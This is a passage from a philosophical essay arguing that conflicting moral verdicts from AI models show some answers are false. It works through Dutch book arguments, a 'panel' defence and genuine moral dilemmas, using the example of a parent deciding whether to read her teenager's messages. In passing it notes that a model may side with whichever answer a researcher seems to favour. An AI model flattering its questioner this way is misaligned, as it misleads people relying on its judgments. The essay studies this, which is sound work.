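The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the objection that several bets can each be fair without being fair together. Someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both. Christensen later restricted the argument to agents who value only money and value every dollar equally. But according to the Encyclopedia, the fault may then lie in the combination of such an agent's beliefs and preferences, not in the beliefs alone.

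### One of the two answers is false

We don't need to imagine bets or trades to see the problem with inconsistent outright moral verdicts. If a model calls an act wrong in one conversation and says in another that the same act isn't wrong, one of the answers is false. Christensen needs bets because a degree of belief, such as 0.7, is neither true nor false, so two degrees of belief can't contradict each other in the ordinary way.

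David Lewis, whom Levy quotes, made much the same point about Dutch books. He argued that anyone vulnerable to one has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, and that this "may or may not be risky, but it is in any case irrational". With the teenager's messages, the contradictory opinions are already visible.

Conflicting verdicts also set a minimum on how many of a model's answers are false, even when nobody knows which verdict is right. If a model calls an act wrong in seven wordings of the same question and not wrong in three, at least three of its ten answers are false. In general, if k of n answers go one way and n − k go the other, the number of false answers is at least the smaller of k and n − k.

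Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a change in point of view altered 24.3 percent of verdicts on forum quarrels. If the retold story is the same case and has only one correct verdict, at least one verdict in each conflicting pair is wrong. The models must then have been wrong at least 12 percent of the time across the originals and retellings. They could have been wrong far more often, because two matching verdicts can both be wrong.

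When nobody exploits an inconsistency, the most useful thing it shows is that at least one answer is unreliable. A parent who gets opposite answers can learn this, and so can a developer who has no answer key. Consistent answers don't show that a model is reliable. Checking the refusing model and the complying model separately for consistency would reveal no false answers, but in every case, at least one of them is wrong.

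### Several rankings in one model

One could defend the model by arguing that its verdicts come from several internally consistent rankings, as Chawla and colleagues' results suggest. The model would then be like a panel whose members take turns answering, none of whom contradict themselves.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* shows how training could produce such a panel. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who thinks an act is wrong, and half from one who thinks it isn't. The first author writes formally 70 percent of the time, the second only 30 percent. A model that predicts this text perfectly gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 after a formal question and 0.3 after an informal one. A bettor can sell the model a ticket on "wrong" for 70 cents by asking formally, buy one back for 30 cents by asking informally, and keep 40 cents whether or not the act is wrong. More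 training text of the same kind doesn't help, because the model already predicts it perfectly.

Both probabilities are correct as predictions of what someone writing formally or informally would say. But the parent asked whether she may read the messages, not what such a writer would say, and the style of her question has no bearing on whether she may.

Viewing the model as a panel explains how its verdicts conflict and may mean the model doesn't believe a contradiction, but it doesn't make both verdicts true. When two members of a human panel disagree about whether an act is wrong, at least one of them is mistaken, even if each member's views are consistent.

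### Different contexts as different speakers

A related defence is that each conversation has a different speaker, like the agents of the context described two sections earlier. People are not irrational for disagreeing with each other or for changing their minds. Christensen reports the same objection to Dutch books in which the agent accepts bets at different times, namely that beliefs held at different times need not agree as simultaneous beliefs should.

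One answer is that the model's weights are the same in both conversations, so it was disposed all along to give one verdict to one wording and the opposite verdict to the other. The conflict therefore seems to exist at a single time rather than result from a change between conversations.

Christensen discusses a similar argument and finds it too quick, because someone can have a disposition without endorsing it. He imagines being disposed to feel strongly, on hearing that a friend is trying to quit smoking, that the friend will succeed. He might still see no reason now to bet on it. Similarly, a model may be disposed to approve of reading the messages when the parent sounds frightened, but not endorse that approval when someone asks calmly.

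A researcher could test whether a model endorses both answers by putting them into one conversation and asking which it stands by. If the model withdraws one, it has retracted a mistake. If it affirms both of the same act, it has contradicted itself, and the conflict can no longer be attributed to two different speakers. The test is imperfect because a model may side with whichever answer the researcher seems to favour, so the researcher should vary the order and wording.

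The defence works best when a user assigns the speakers. Andrews recommends testing consistency within a fixed role, because it isn't clear that a model's answers should agree across roles. If a law student asks a model to argue first for the prosecution and then for the defendant, the speeches ought to conflict. But the parent assigned no roles and asked the same assistant twice. Even if we treat its answers as coming from two speakers, one of them misled her.

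This limits what a test like Andrews's can establish. A model could be perfectly consistent within each of two roles, a stern grandparent and an easy-going friend, and pass the test in both. A parent couldn't tell from the results which role she would get.

### Genuine dilemmas

The last defence is that the situation is at fault. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in 1980 that a moral dilemma need not show that anyone's principles are inconsistent. In her view, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them. "Keep your promises" passes this test, even though a person may make two promises and then find that she can't keep both.

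Suppose the parent promised her teenager never to read his messages, and promised his doctor that she would check them for signs of self-harm. In one conversation the model concludes that reading them would be wrong, and in another that not reading them would be wrong. On Marcus's view, both conclusions may be right. The parent will do wrong whatever she does, but her principles are still consistent, because in luckier circumstances the two promises would not have clashed.

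This defence covers fewer conflicts than it seems to. "Reading is wrong" and "not reading is wrong" are about different acts, so both can be true in a dilemma. But in the original example, the model called the same act, reading the messages, wrong and later acceptable. A dilemma can't make both of those verdicts true. If reading the messages is wrong because it breaks a promise, it isn't also acceptable.

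Even where the defence applies, the model's answers should reflect the dilemma. An adviser who believes the parent cannot keep both promises would tell her about both and perhaps suggest asking the teenager or the doctor to release her from one. If a model confidently forbids reading in one conversation and confidently demands it in the next, each answer leaves out one side of the dilemma.
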